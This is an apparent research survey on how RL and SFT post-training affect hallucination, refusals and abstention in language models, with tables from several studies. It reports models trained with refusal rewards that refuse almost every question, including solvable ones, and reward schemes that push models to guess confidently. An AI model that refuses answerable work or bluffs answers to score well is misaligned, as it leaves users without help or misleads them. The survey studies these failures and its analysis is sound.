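Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* that RL improves recall by teaching a model to navigate what it has stored. In one of their examples, a model must say what medical code 57.95 means. A reasoning model first recalls the code's chapter, then the range 57.0 to 57.99, and then the procedure, replacing a urinary catheter. An ordinary chat model tends to answer at once and get it wrong. On a test of such codes, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with RL, beat DeepSeek-V3 by 24 points. When both models were prompted to work through the hierarchy first, the gap shrank to 7.5 points, so V3 evidently had much of the knowledge.

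Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these two models differ in more than RL, so they also ran a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen 3 8B on PopQA questions that it couldn't answer and whose subject and answer never occurred together in a large text corpus. They tested it on questions about other relations, whose subject and answer often occurred together but which the model had failed to answer correctly in three runs. RL raised accuracy on this test from zero to 10.1%, and SFT on the same training questions raised it to 1.0%.

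Navigation can't be the whole explanation, because the models in Yang's experiments wrote no intermediate steps and still improved. The model had probably never seen most of the facts in Zhang's training set, so many of the rewarded answers must have been inferences or lucky guesses. The same goes for some of the rare correct answers in Yang's hardest set. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 whether the model recalled, inferred or guessed it, so RL may improve recall and encourage guessing at the same time.

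The two papers also disagree about the value of training against wrong answers, which GRPO does and rejection fine-tuning doesn't. Yang and colleagues found GRPO clearly better and concluded that training against wrong answers matters. Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference, with 9.6% for rejection fine-tuning and 10.1% for GRPO. One likely reason is that Zhang's version of rejection fine-tuning generated new rollouts for every batch, while Yang's did so once per pass through the data. In Zhang's experiment, GRPO fell to 7.7% when it refreshed its rollouts once per pass and to 3.4% when it never refreshed them. Fresh rollouts therefore clearly help, but how much training against wrong answers adds is still unclear.

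Neither result shows that a model can tell when it doesn't know an answer. Yang's prompt asked for "a single entity", so a model that followed it had to give a wrong answer whenever it failed to recall the right one. Hallucination did fall on Natural Questions, with errors dropping from about 70% to 54%, but a user still can't tell from the answers which ones are wrong. The experiment also doesn't measure whether the model could have declined to answer any of the questions it got wrong.

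### How refusals lose out

Refusals disappear under GRPO because a reward for correct answers alone treats them as wrong answers. Suppose one of the three wrong rollouts in the Rosenblatt Award example were "I don't know" instead of a name. Its advantage would be about $-0.58$, the same as for the wrong names, or zero if no rollout were correct. The reward therefore lowers the probability of a refusal whenever another rollout is correct, and never raises it. Since the model uses the same weights for every question, it may also stop refusing questions that nobody could answer.

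Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured this on such questions. They used PPO to train four models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, rewarding only correct answers. The models were Qwen 2.5 7B, its instruction-tuned version, Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B, and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. They prompted each model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

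The researchers created Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM) by having OpenAI's o3-mini remove or blur essential information in solvable problems to make them unanswerable. In one original problem, consecutive positive integers *beginning with 1* are written on a blackboard. Someone erases one number, the average of the rest is $35\tfrac{7}{17}$, and the task is to find the erased number. Without the words "beginning with 1", the problem has more than one solution. A model trained with ordinary RL answered 37, on the assumption that there were 18 numbers. That works for the numbers 27 to 44, but erasing 21 from the numbers 18 to 52 gives the same average.

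The four models refused few of the unanswerable problems in the SUM test set before RL, and 0% to 2% of them afterward. On UMWP, a separate set of unanswerable word problems, the instruction-tuned Qwen model's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%. The paper's headline figure, a drop of more than 80% in refusal rates, is relative to these low starting points.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with SUM problems and gave a reward of 1 for refusing them. The next table compares this with ordinary RL. SelfAware has factual questions, GSM8K has school-level word problems, and AMC 2023 has 40 competition problems.

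| Model | UMWP: refused | SelfAware: refused | GSM8K: correct | AMC 2023: correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

For the three larger models, including a small share of unanswerable problems in the training data was enough to restore refusals. The smallest model barely changed when the share was 10%, but refused about 90% of unanswerable questions when it was 30%. Shi and colleagues call the loss of accuracy on solvable problems minimal, which seems to understate it. The AMC scores are noisy, but they fell for all four models, by up to 10 points. When half of the training problems were unanswerable, average accuracy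 on solvable ones fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

Some of this loss in accuracy may come from faulty training data. When two of the researchers checked a sample of the problems o3-mini had rewritten, about 87% met their criteria for an unanswerable problem. If some of the remaining 13% were still solvable, the reward taught the model to refuse problems it should have solved.

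### Unmeasured over-refusal

The most striking results in the table are for SelfAware, because the models learned to refuse factual questions after training only on maths problems. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, but their evaluation can't show this because it didn't measure over-refusal on answerable factual questions. It included only the unanswerable questions from SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located, and all five tests with answerable questions were in maths or physics. A model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100% on SelfAware and lose nothing on the other tests.

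A careful reader can tell from the question about aliens that nobody can answer it. The Rosenblatt question looks ordinary, and whether a model should decline it depends on what that model has learned. Training on flawed maths problems may teach a model to spot flawed questions without teaching it anything about its own ignorance. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also used only the unanswerable parts of SelfAware and SUM, although it reported lower hallucination rates on TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

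Other experiments give some reason to expect over-refusal. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model trained with SFT on SUM problems and then with RL on ordinary maths abstained 26.1% of the time in one setting, and was less accurate on answerable questions than the paper's proposed method. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a heavy penalty for wrong answers led a model to decline at least 99% of maths problems, including every one it had previously solved in eight out of eight attempts. Shi's reward has no such penalty, but it also does little to prevent over-refusal, since refusing a solvable problem scores no lower than getting it wrong. *Abstain-R1* (2026), by contrast, subtracts a point for refusing a solvable problem.

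### Li and Ng's three theorems

A model answers questions it should decline because it gets no reward for refusing. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, published at NeurIPS as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, Li and Ng (2025) argue that rewarding only the final answer also fills a model's reasoning with false statements, and they offer three theorems to explain why.

The first theorem concerns noise. Let $p$ be the probability of a correct answer and $v$ the gradient of that answer's log-probability. Under the simplest RL algorithm, one sampled answer changes the weights in the direction $v$ with probability $p$ and otherwise changes nothing. The average update is $pv$, and its variance is

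$$p(1-p)\,\lVert v \rVert^2.$$

With $v$ fixed, this variance is largest at $p = 0.5$ and shrinks to zero as $p$ does, although Li and Ng describe it as extremely high when $p$ is small. The variance relative to the squared average does grow as $p$ shrinks. This ratio is $(1-p)/p$, or 99 when $p$ is 1%, so learning from rare successes is erratic.

Under their second theorem, a model must keep its answers varied to find the rare correct ones, and this variety (entropy) brings more false statements. But the reward doesn't force answers to stay varied, so ordinary RL may not meet this condition for successful exploration. In Yang's experiments, RL moved correct answers to the top of the distribution, which suggests less variety.

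The third theorem covers a model that always gives the same wrong answer. Every rollout receives zero reward, so the gradient is zero and the model does not change. Li and Ng call this a spurious local optimum, although "plateau" would be a better word because zero is the lowest possible reward.

All three theorems address why RL may fail to correct an error, but they don't show that it creates new ones. Noisy updates might damage other knowledge through the shared weights, much as new facts interfere with old ones during SFT, but the theorems don't cover this. They also leave out refusals, which offer a simpler explanation for at least some of the extra hallucinations.

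### Six pairs of models

The experiments behind the claim compare six reasoning models with six ordinary ones. The reasoning models do hallucinate more on all three tests that Li and Ng use, but four of the six never went through reasoning RL. They are distilled models, trained by SFT on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, and they have some of the worst scores. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave truthful answers 6.9% of the time, against 36.7% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. That result is evidence against SFT, if it is evidence against any training method. Zhang and colleagues also found that a distilled model recalled facts less well than a reasoning model trained with RL. The distilled model repeated phrases like "wait" without giving up its first guess.

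That leaves two pairs in which the reasoning model did go through RL. On TruthfulQA, DeepSeek-R1 scored 45.2% and DeepSeek-V3 53.0%. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite order on PopQA, with 51.3% for R1 and 43.0% for V3. R1 therefore seems to hallucinate more than V3 on questions about misconceptions but less on questions about obscure facts.

One of Li and Ng's tests also looks unreliable. In HaluEval-QA, the model chooses which of two answers is correct, so random choice would score about 50%. The distilled Qwen model scored 11.6%, and QwQ-32B, the other model trained with RL, scored 29.6%. Lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain scores that far below chance. Incomplete or badly formatted answers probably explain part of the gap, and Li and Ng found some incomplete outputs when they examined R1's errors by hand.

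Yin, Sha and colleagues, in *The Reasoning Trap*, provide better evidence that RL can cause hallucination, because they varied the training itself. As they strengthened a model's reasoning through RL, it hallucinated more often about tools (external programs that a model can call). Their tests offered either no tool or only unsuitable ones, so the right response was to decline. A reported increase in hallucinations in OpenAI's reasoning model o3 partly motivated the study. The result supports the account based on lost refusals at least as well as the three theorems.

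### Checking each step

Li and Ng's remedy doesn't depend on their theory being right. In Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), a checking model compares each sentence of the reasoning with passages from Wikipedia. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, $-1$ if they contradict it, and 0 if they do neither. The reward for a rollout with $N$ sentences $z_1,\dots,z_N$ is

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{\text{fact}}(z_j),$$

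where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is still 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

FSPO then corrects the advantage sentence by sentence. Suppose a rollout reaches the right answer and has an advantage of $+0.9$, but one of its sentences contradicts the evidence. Plain GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so it would make that sentence more likely too. FSPO changes the advantage of that sentence's tokens to $-0.9$. In a rollout with a negative advantage, it makes the advantage positive for supported sentences, so that training reinforces them.

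Li and Ng used FSPO to train three models on 2,000 factual questions that need several steps and about 8,000 maths problems. They applied the sentence checks only to the factual questions. The Qwen 2.5 7B base model rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 65.2% to 89.5% on GSM8K, and the other two models also improved on both. These figures compare FSPO with the model before any of this training, so they include whatever plain RL would have achieved on the same data. In a separate comparison on HaluEval-QA and a maths test, FSPO stayed ahead of plain GRPO on both. Li and Ng don't claim that plain GRPO left the model worse than it started, though their account of hallucination would lead us to expect it to. FSPO's reasoning also contained more supported statements than GRPO's at about the same length, so padding with easy facts doesn't seem to explain the gain.

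The method needs reference passages for every question it checks, and it still does not encourage abstention. A rollout with three supported sentences followed by a wrong answer that the checker scores as neutral gets a reward of 0.75, while a rollout that consists only of "I don't know" gets 0.

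## How the two stages affect each other

Developers usually run RL on a model that has already been through SFT. The SFT model generates the first rollouts, so the reward can initially reinforce only what that model already produces. The SFT model is usually also the reference for the KL penalty, and it often generates the answers used to train a reward model. A fault from SFT can therefore survive RL, and some rewards only work after a suitable SFT stage.

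### Giving the reward something to select

RL can only reinforce answers that the policy samples. Suppose a developer rewards a model for abstaining on questions it can't answer. If the SFT model abstains on such a question with probability 0.01, a group of eight rollouts contains at least one abstention with probability $1 - 0.99^8$, or 7.7%. In the other groups, no rollout earns the reward, so the reward has no effect. If the SFT model abstains with probability 0.2, 83% of groups contain an abstention.

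An SFT stage that prepares the policy in this way is called a cold start. *Abstain-R1* used about equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions in its cold start, to avoid biasing the model towards answering or refusing before RL began. A cold start can also teach only the format. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) reports an experiment on a search agent, a model that looks things up with a search tool before it answers. RL reached about the same final accuracy with or without a cold start, but without one, training sometimes collapsed and the model produced garbled commands that the search tool couldn't run.

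More abstentions in the sample can also cause trouble, because GRPO can reinforce them too strongly. If 15 of 16 rollouts on a hard question are wrong and score 0, and the other abstains and scores 0.05, the abstention's advantage is about $+3.9$. It would be the same if abstaining scored 0.9, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. *KARL* states the general rule that in a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, abstaining gets a positive advantage whenever it scores any higher than a wrong answer.

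If one of the 15 wrong answers were instead correct and scored 1, the group's mean would rise to 0.066, and the abstention's reward of 0.05 would be just below it. The effect of a small abstention reward therefore depends on how often a group contains a correct answer. If a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, 44% of groups of 16 will have no correct rollout. If it answers correctly 20% of the time, only 3% of groups will have none.

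### The same refusal reward with and without a cold start

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, tested this on a search agent built from the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B. The agent searched Wikipedia to answer questions that combine several facts. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one 0, and a refusal a fixed amount in between. One version of the agent went straight to GRPO. The other first trained on 5,000 successful searches by a larger model. These are average results on three tests:

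| Starting point | Reward for refusing | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cold start | 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 49.0% |
| No cold start | 0.05 | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| No cold start | 0.20 | 0.0% | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| Cold start | 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Cold start | 0.20 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Cold start | 0.80 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 13.3% |

Without a cold start, a refusal reward of only 0.05 taught the agent to refuse almost everything. A likely reason is that GRPO normalises rewards within each group, and a weaker agent has more groups without a correct answer. Once every rollout is a refusal, all the rewards are equal, so the agent can't learn to answer again. After the cold start, a reward of 0.20 produced a trade-off instead, with wrong answers falling by 16 points and correct ones by 6.

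In another experiment, the cold start had the opposite effect and made the agent too reluctant to refuse. The researchers gave no special reward for refusing, but mixed unanswerable questions into the RL data. When these made up 30% of the data, the agent without a cold start refused 52% of the test questions, and the agent with one refused only 1.8%. The cold start had contained only successful searches, and the agent refused no test questions after SFT alone. RL therefore had few refusals to reinforce. There must have been some, since the same agent did learn to refuse when given the fixed refusal reward. However, that reward applied to every question, not just 30% of them.

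A better reward can partly replace the cold start. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the reward for refusing a question depends on how often the model could already answer it, and the reward falls when the agent refuses too much. With this reward, the agent without a cold start no longer collapsed. It answered 45.9% of questions correctly and 29.5% incorrectly, compared with 52.9% and 27.9% with a cold start. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from skill at searching, because SFT alone already gave 53.0% correct answers.

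This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of training with and without SFT before RL that rewards avoiding false answers, but it is limited. The cold start changed both the agent's skill and its habits, and the agent trained without one began from an instruction-tuned model, which had already had SFT from its developer. The researchers also trained SFT models on data with 10% to 30% refusals, and these refused 11% to 13% of test questions, but the paper doesn't report what happens when RL with a refusal reward starts from them. That experiment would show whether refusal examples help a model learn from the reward when to answer and when to refuse.

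### What the KL penalty preserves

Zhang and colleagues removed the KL penalty, so their results come from what the agent sampled and not from a pull towards the SFT model. With the penalty, the SFT model would have a second and more lasting influence. Suppose abstaining on an unknown question scores 0.2 more than a wrong answer and the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 0.1. In the exact solution of the RL objective, the odds of abstaining are then $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times what they were after SFT. A model that abstained 1% of the time after SFT would end at 7%, and one that abstained 20% of the time would end at 65%. Sampling more rollouts wouldn't close this gap, because the optimum itself depends on the SFT model.

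The KL penalty protects both accurate knowledge and a habit of guessing. It also can't restore abilities the policy has lost in other areas. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that their RL stage made a model worse at several standard tests, including two of reading comprehension. Increasing the KL penalty greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored the reading scores. Using the original GPT-3 as the reference instead of the SFT model gave similar results. Adding ordinary pre-training text to the RL updates worked better.

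Even without a penalty, RL may stay close to its starting point. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared models that had learned a new task equally well through SFT or RL, and found that the RL models had forgotten less. The further a model's output distribution on the new task had moved from the original, measured by KL divergence, the more the model had forgotten. They argue that RL tends towards nearby solutions because it trains on the model's own answers, while SFT can pull the model towards a distribution arbitrarily far away. If so, running RL after SFT is a fairly safe way to add a behaviour, but there is little reason to expect it to restore facts that interference damaged during SFT.

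### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues made the first well-known comparison of the two stages in their InstructGPT paper. They trained GPT-3 on human-written answers, then used PPO with a reward model based on human preferences. In closed-domain tasks such as summarisation, where an answer should use only the text supplied, human labelers separately marked whether the answer made something up. These marks were used for evaluation, not in the reward.

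OpenAI's January 2022 announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, gives hallucination rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% after SFT and 17.2% for InstructGPT. Both trained models hallucinated far less than GPT-3, but the RL stage more than doubled the rate after SFT. In their paper's results section, Ouyang and colleagues compare the PPO models' rate only with GPT-3's, which makes RL look better than it was.

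TruthfulQA gave the opposite result. GPT-3 scored 0.224, the SFT model 0.206 and InstructGPT 0.413. RL therefore seems to have made the model better at avoiding popular misconceptions but more likely to add unsupported details to a summary. The reward may explain the unsupported details, because people can prefer an answer for its detail without noticing that the source doesn't support all of it, though this comparison can't test that explanation. Whether SFT followed by RL is more truthful than SFT alone can therefore depend on the type of hallucination.

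### Changing both stages for factuality

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) changed the SFT data and the preference data separately, so we can see whether the improvements are additive. They began with a pilot in which Llama 2 7B wrote biographies. When the prompt included retrieved documents, 55% of the claims in the biographies were supported, compared with 39% without the documents.

SFT on biographies written with documents made the model less factual than SFT on biographies it had written from memory, with 35.7% of its claims supported instead of 37.9%. DPO widened the gap. With the document-based biographies as preferred answers and the model's own as rejected ones, only 23.5% of claims were supported, and the average biography contained 35 unsupported claims. When both answers in each pair came from the model's own memory and were ranked by FActScore, 41.6% of claims were supported.

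The document-based biographies contained about 35 claims each, slightly fewer than the model's own, but DPO on them produced biographies with about 48, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. The preferred answers all contained detail that the model couldn't have produced from memory. It seems to have learned to write such detail even without documents to support it.

For their main experiment, Lin and colleagues used Llama 2 70B and general instructions from Open Assistant. Their factual SFT keeps the human answers to instructions that don't need facts, such as requests for stories. For fact-based instructions, it replaces the human answers with ones the base model generated with five examples in its prompt. Standard DPO then uses pairs of answers that the SFT model generated and scored for helpfulness. Factual DPO adds pairs in which the preferred answer has the highest factual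 precision among several samples and the rejected one has the lowest. A separate checker with access to retrieved documents measures this precision.

The next table gives the claims per biography and the share of supported claims on three tests. Alpaca Fact and FAVA contain a wider range of factual instructions.

| SFT | DPO | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA |
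| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | None | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% | 38.6% | 54.4% |
| Standard | Standard | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% | 41.6% | 52.9% |
| Standard | Factual | 23.7 | 30.3 | 44.9% | 45.0% | 56.4% |
| Factual | None | 19.9 | 19.5 | 49.5% | 41.4% | 54.2% |
| Factual | Standard | 24.0 | 28.7 | 46.3% | 43.9% | 55.0% |
| Factual | Factual | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% | 48.7% | 58.9% |

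Compared with standard training in both stages, factual SFT alone adds between 2 and 4 points to the share of supported claims, factual DPO alone adds about 3, and the two together add between 6 and 7. The gains are roughly additive, so neither change makes the other unnecessary. The model trained with both was also about as helpful as the standard one, winning 51.2% of comparisons with it.

In biographies, the fully factual model makes 28.5 unsupported claims on average, more than the 26.8 made by a model with standard SFT and no DPO. Its precision is still higher because it adds more true claims than false ones. Both kinds of DPO in the table include the pairs graded for helpfulness, which encourage longer answers. With only factual pairs after standard SFT, unsupported claims fell to 23.9, but the model won only 40.8% of comparisons with the standard one. The base model, prompted with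 five example biographies, had the highest share of supported claims, at 53.1%.

Changing SFT in this experiment also changed the DPO training data, because the SFT model wrote the answers for the preference pairs. Some of the benefit of factual SFT may therefore have come from better pairs rather than a better starting point. A cleaner test would use the same pairs for both SFT models, although some of those pairs would be unlike what one of the models writes.

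### Reward models with the same blind spots

Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that a model asked an unfamiliar question tends to give answers like those in the unfamiliar examples from its fine-tuning data. It invents a specific answer if those examples had specific answers, and tends to say "I don't know" if they said that. Their explanation covers both SFT and reward models. The experiments used TriviaQA and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and varied the supervision in SFT, RL and reward-model training.

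The reasoning is easiest to see for a reward model that predicts a score between 0 and 1 for a claim. If it can't tell whether unfamiliar claims are true, it minimises its squared error by giving them all the average score of such claims in its training data:

$$\hat{r}(x,y) \approx \mathbb{E}\left[r \mid \text{unfamiliar}\right].$$

Suppose 70% of the unfamiliar claims in the reward model's training data were true. The reward model will then score a newly invented claim at about 0.7, and if it scores an abstention at 0.5, the policy learns to invent claims. If only 10% were true, the same claim would score about 0.1, and the policy would learn to abstain. The reward model cannot tell whether the claim is true in either case, but its mistakes are less harmful in the second.

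Kang and colleagues found that such errors could seriously weaken RL for factuality in long answers. They proposed training reward models to be conservative, so that they don't overrate claims they can't judge, and this improved biographies and plot summaries of books and films. Their account also fits the pilot in *FLAME*, where training on detailed answers from retrieved documents taught the model to write details it didn't know.

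A policy and its reward model often come from the same pre-trained model, so they are likely to lack the same facts. The reward model then gives little useful guidance on the questions where the policy is most likely to hallucinate. A checker that looks facts up in documents, like the one Lin and colleagues used, avoids this problem if it finds the right document.

### Reasoning models with one stage or both

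Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared published reasoning models according to how their developers had trained them. They tested whether each model recalled facts more or less accurately than a related model without reasoning training. Their conclusion is that SFT followed by RL reduces hallucination, and that either stage alone increases it. These are some of their results:

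| Training | Models compared | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT and RL | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| SFT and RL | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| RL only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| RL only | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| RL only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
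| SFT only | Llama 3.1 8B → distilled from R1 | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| SFT only | Llama 3.3 70B → distilled from R1 | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

All four models trained with both stages improved on both tests, and all five trained with only SFT lost accuracy on average. The result for R1 conflicts with Li and Ng's finding that it hallucinates more than V3. But Yao and colleagues trained no models themselves, and they acknowledge that a proper test would control the data and training settings.

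The baselines are a bigger problem than the paper suggests. DeepSeek-R1 was trained from V3's base model, but the paper compares it with the instruction-tuned V3. For Qwen3-32B, the paper compares the same model with reasoning turned off and on, which measures the effect of thinking before answering rather than the effect of training. The small GLM model's true base was never released. GLM-4-Z1-32B is the only model trained with both stages that is compared with its own base, and it improved by 0.6 and 2.7 points.

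The results for RL alone may also be due less to the missing SFT stage than to the training tasks, which were maths or similar problems. Yang and colleagues applied GRPO directly to factual questions, without a cold start, and found large gains in recall. Unfinished answers also count as wrong in the accuracy score, even though the model hasn't asserted anything false.

Some of the models failed in this way. Yao and colleagues describe two behaviours in the wrong answers. In flaw repetition, the model keeps repeating the same flawed reasoning. DeepMath-Zero repeated an invented quotation when asked about a line of dialogue in the series *House of the Dragon*, and never gave a final answer. In think-answer mismatch, the answer contradicts the reasoning. A distilled model concluded in its reasoning that Freddie Keppard had founded a jazz group, the Red Hot Peppers, but named Fred Hager in its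 answer.

On TriviaQA, flaw repetition appeared in 14.7% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers and mismatch in 4.3%, compared with 5.8% and 1.0% for GLM-4-Z1-32B. Most of DeepMath-Zero's errors must therefore have another cause. Even if all the affected answers had been right, it would have recovered about 12 of the 20 points it lost.

Yao and colleagues suspect a loss of calibration. They sampled ten answers to each question, measured the model's confidence as the share that agreed with the most common answer, and compared this with its accuracy. The average gap fell from 0.146 to 0.12 for the GLM model with both stages. It rose by 0.042 for DeepMath-Zero and by 0.015 and 0.073 for two models with SFT alone. These results fit their conclusion, though four models are a small sample. They also report that a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, predicted errors less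 well after SFT or RL alone. That evidence looks unreliable, because nine of the ten probe accuracies in the paper are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores.

Forgetting caused by large weight changes doesn't explain the pattern either. On average, GLM-4-Z1-32B's weights moved almost 300 times as far from their base-model values as DeepMath-Zero's did, but DeepMath-Zero lost far more accuracy. This doesn't contradict *RL's Razor*, which ties forgetting to changes in a model's outputs rather than its weights.

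### Mixing the two losses

A developer could skip RL and use SFT alone to teach the desired behaviour by example, but the results of *Features as Rewards* (2026) suggest that this can be much less effective. The paper used RL to train a model to correct or retract its own hallucinations, with a reward based on the model's internal features. In a test that covered both how often the model hallucinated and how well it dealt with the errors, SFT achieved less than a third of the reduction that RL did.

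Another option is to keep both and train on them together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \mu\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the negative of the RL objective and $\mu$ sets the weight of imitation. Jiang and colleagues describe several versions. One gives the model the beginning of a reference answer, applies the SFT loss to that part, and uses RL on the continuation that the model writes. Another switches between the losses, using RL when the model's rollouts do well and SFT when they do badly. A third adds an SFT loss to DPO, to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the preference signal.

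Switching to SFT when rollouts fail solves the problem of groups in which every answer is wrong. On a maths problem, a worked solution may teach a method the model can reuse. On an obscure factual question, the rollouts fail because the model doesn't know the fact, and imitating the answer may teach it to guess. A mixed method for factual questions would need to distinguish facts the model can recall with difficulty from facts it doesn't know, and use a refusal as the training example for those it doesn't know. Jiang and colleagues' survey covers mixed methods mainly as ways to improve reasoning, so their effect on hallucination is largely unknown.

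### Preferences before post-training

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, move the preference stage earlier, into continued training of a base model. They argue that many hallucinations occur because the model assigns a high probability to a common answer and a low probability to the true one. When asked what Yungay is the capital of, one model ranked the correct answer, Yungay Province, 29th among 50 candidates. Its probability was about $10^{-32}$, so ordinary RL would in practice never sample it.

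Their method supplies the correct answer instead of relying on the model to sample it. For each type of question, they collect the model's 20 most frequent answers. They pair the correct answer with wrong ones from this list, apply DPO to the pairs, and add the usual next-token loss on the correct statement. Despite its name, the method isn't RL with fresh rollouts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two Qwen 3 base models on PopQA and on a set of facts from Wikidata.

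| Training | PopQA, 4B | PopQA, 8B | Wikidata, 4B | Wikidata, 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.1 | 16.3 | 20.7 | 24.0 |
| DPO only | 9.7 | 13.1 | 33.8 | 38.5 |
| Next-token loss only | 30.0 | 38.5 | 37.4 | 31.5 |
| Both | 37.7 | 48.6 | 46.2 | 47.6 |

The combination was best in every case. On PopQA, DPO alone made both models worse. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between $s_w$ and $s_l$, the changes in the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. If the rejected answer's log-probability falls by 5 and the preferred answer's by 2, the loss improves even though the correct answer has become less likely. The next-token loss prevents this by directly increasing the correct answer's probability.

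These gains mostly show that the models learned the facts they were taught. Liu and colleagues trained on about 13,000 of the roughly 14,000 PopQA questions, and the main paper describes no separate test set. They didn't measure abstention, or whether the model became less accurate on facts outside the training data, which is where interference would appear. They did test general abilities and saw no noticeable overall decline, although the 4-billion-parameter model's score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 71.8% to 66.1%.

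The case for acting before post-training is also weaker than Liu and colleagues suggest. They argue that knowledge is more rigid in instruction-tuned models, but when they applied the same method to the instruction-tuned version of the 4-billion-parameter model, its accuracy rose almost as much as the base model's. The gains were 22.5 points on PopQA, compared with 24.6 for the base model, and 23.5 points on the Wikidata facts, compared with 25.6.

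## Rewards for admitting ignorance and stating confidence

When only correct answers are rewarded, refusing never scores higher than guessing, so refusals disappear. A developer can change this by subtracting points for wrong answers or giving some reward for "I don't know". It is easy to calculate how confident a model should be before it answers under such a reward, but trained models often don't follow that threshold, and in several experiments the model stopped answering almost entirely. Another approach is to have the model answer every question and state how likely each answer is to be right, then reward both correct answers and accurate probabilities.

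### When a guess pays

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores $-L$ and an abstention scores $a$. If the model's answer has a chance $p$ of being right, answering scores $p - (1-p)L$ on average. That is more than $a$ when

$$p > \frac{a+L}{1+L}.$$

With $a = 0$, this threshold is 0% for $L = 0$, 50% for $L = 1$ and 75% for $L = 3$. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of naming the right winner of the Rosenblatt Award. A guess then scores 0.4 on average with no penalty, $-0.2$ with a penalty of 1 and $-1.4$ with a penalty of 3, so the model should guess only when there is no penalty.

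Rewarding abstentions has the same effect as penalising errors. Scores of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer also put the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, because doubling each score and subtracting 1 gives 1, 0 and $-1$.

The formula describes the best possible policy, which training may not find. With $L = 0$ and $a = 0.05$, a model should abstain only when it has less than a 5% chance of being right. But when Zhang, Fan and colleagues trained a search agent with this reward and no cold start, it refused almost every question.

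GRPO adds its own distortion because it divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has two rollouts, one an answer and the other an abstention, with $L = 3$. If the answer is right, the rewards are 1 and 0, and the advantages are $+1$ and $-1$. If it is wrong, the rewards are $-3$ and 0, and the advantages are $-1$ and $+1$. The division removes the effect of the penalty's size, so the threshold returns to 50%. The effect is weaker in larger groups, but the penalty a developer sets still doesn't reliably predict the threshold a model will learn from GRPO.

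### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply the case $L = a = 0$ to how the field grades its models. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. If a grader gives 1 for the right date and 0 for anything else, a random date scores 1/365 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. With a penalty of 1 for errors, a random date would score about $-0.99$ on average.

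They prove more generally that under such a grader, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the possible answers. Some answer must have at least a small chance of being right, so guessing it has a higher expected score than abstaining, which earns nothing.

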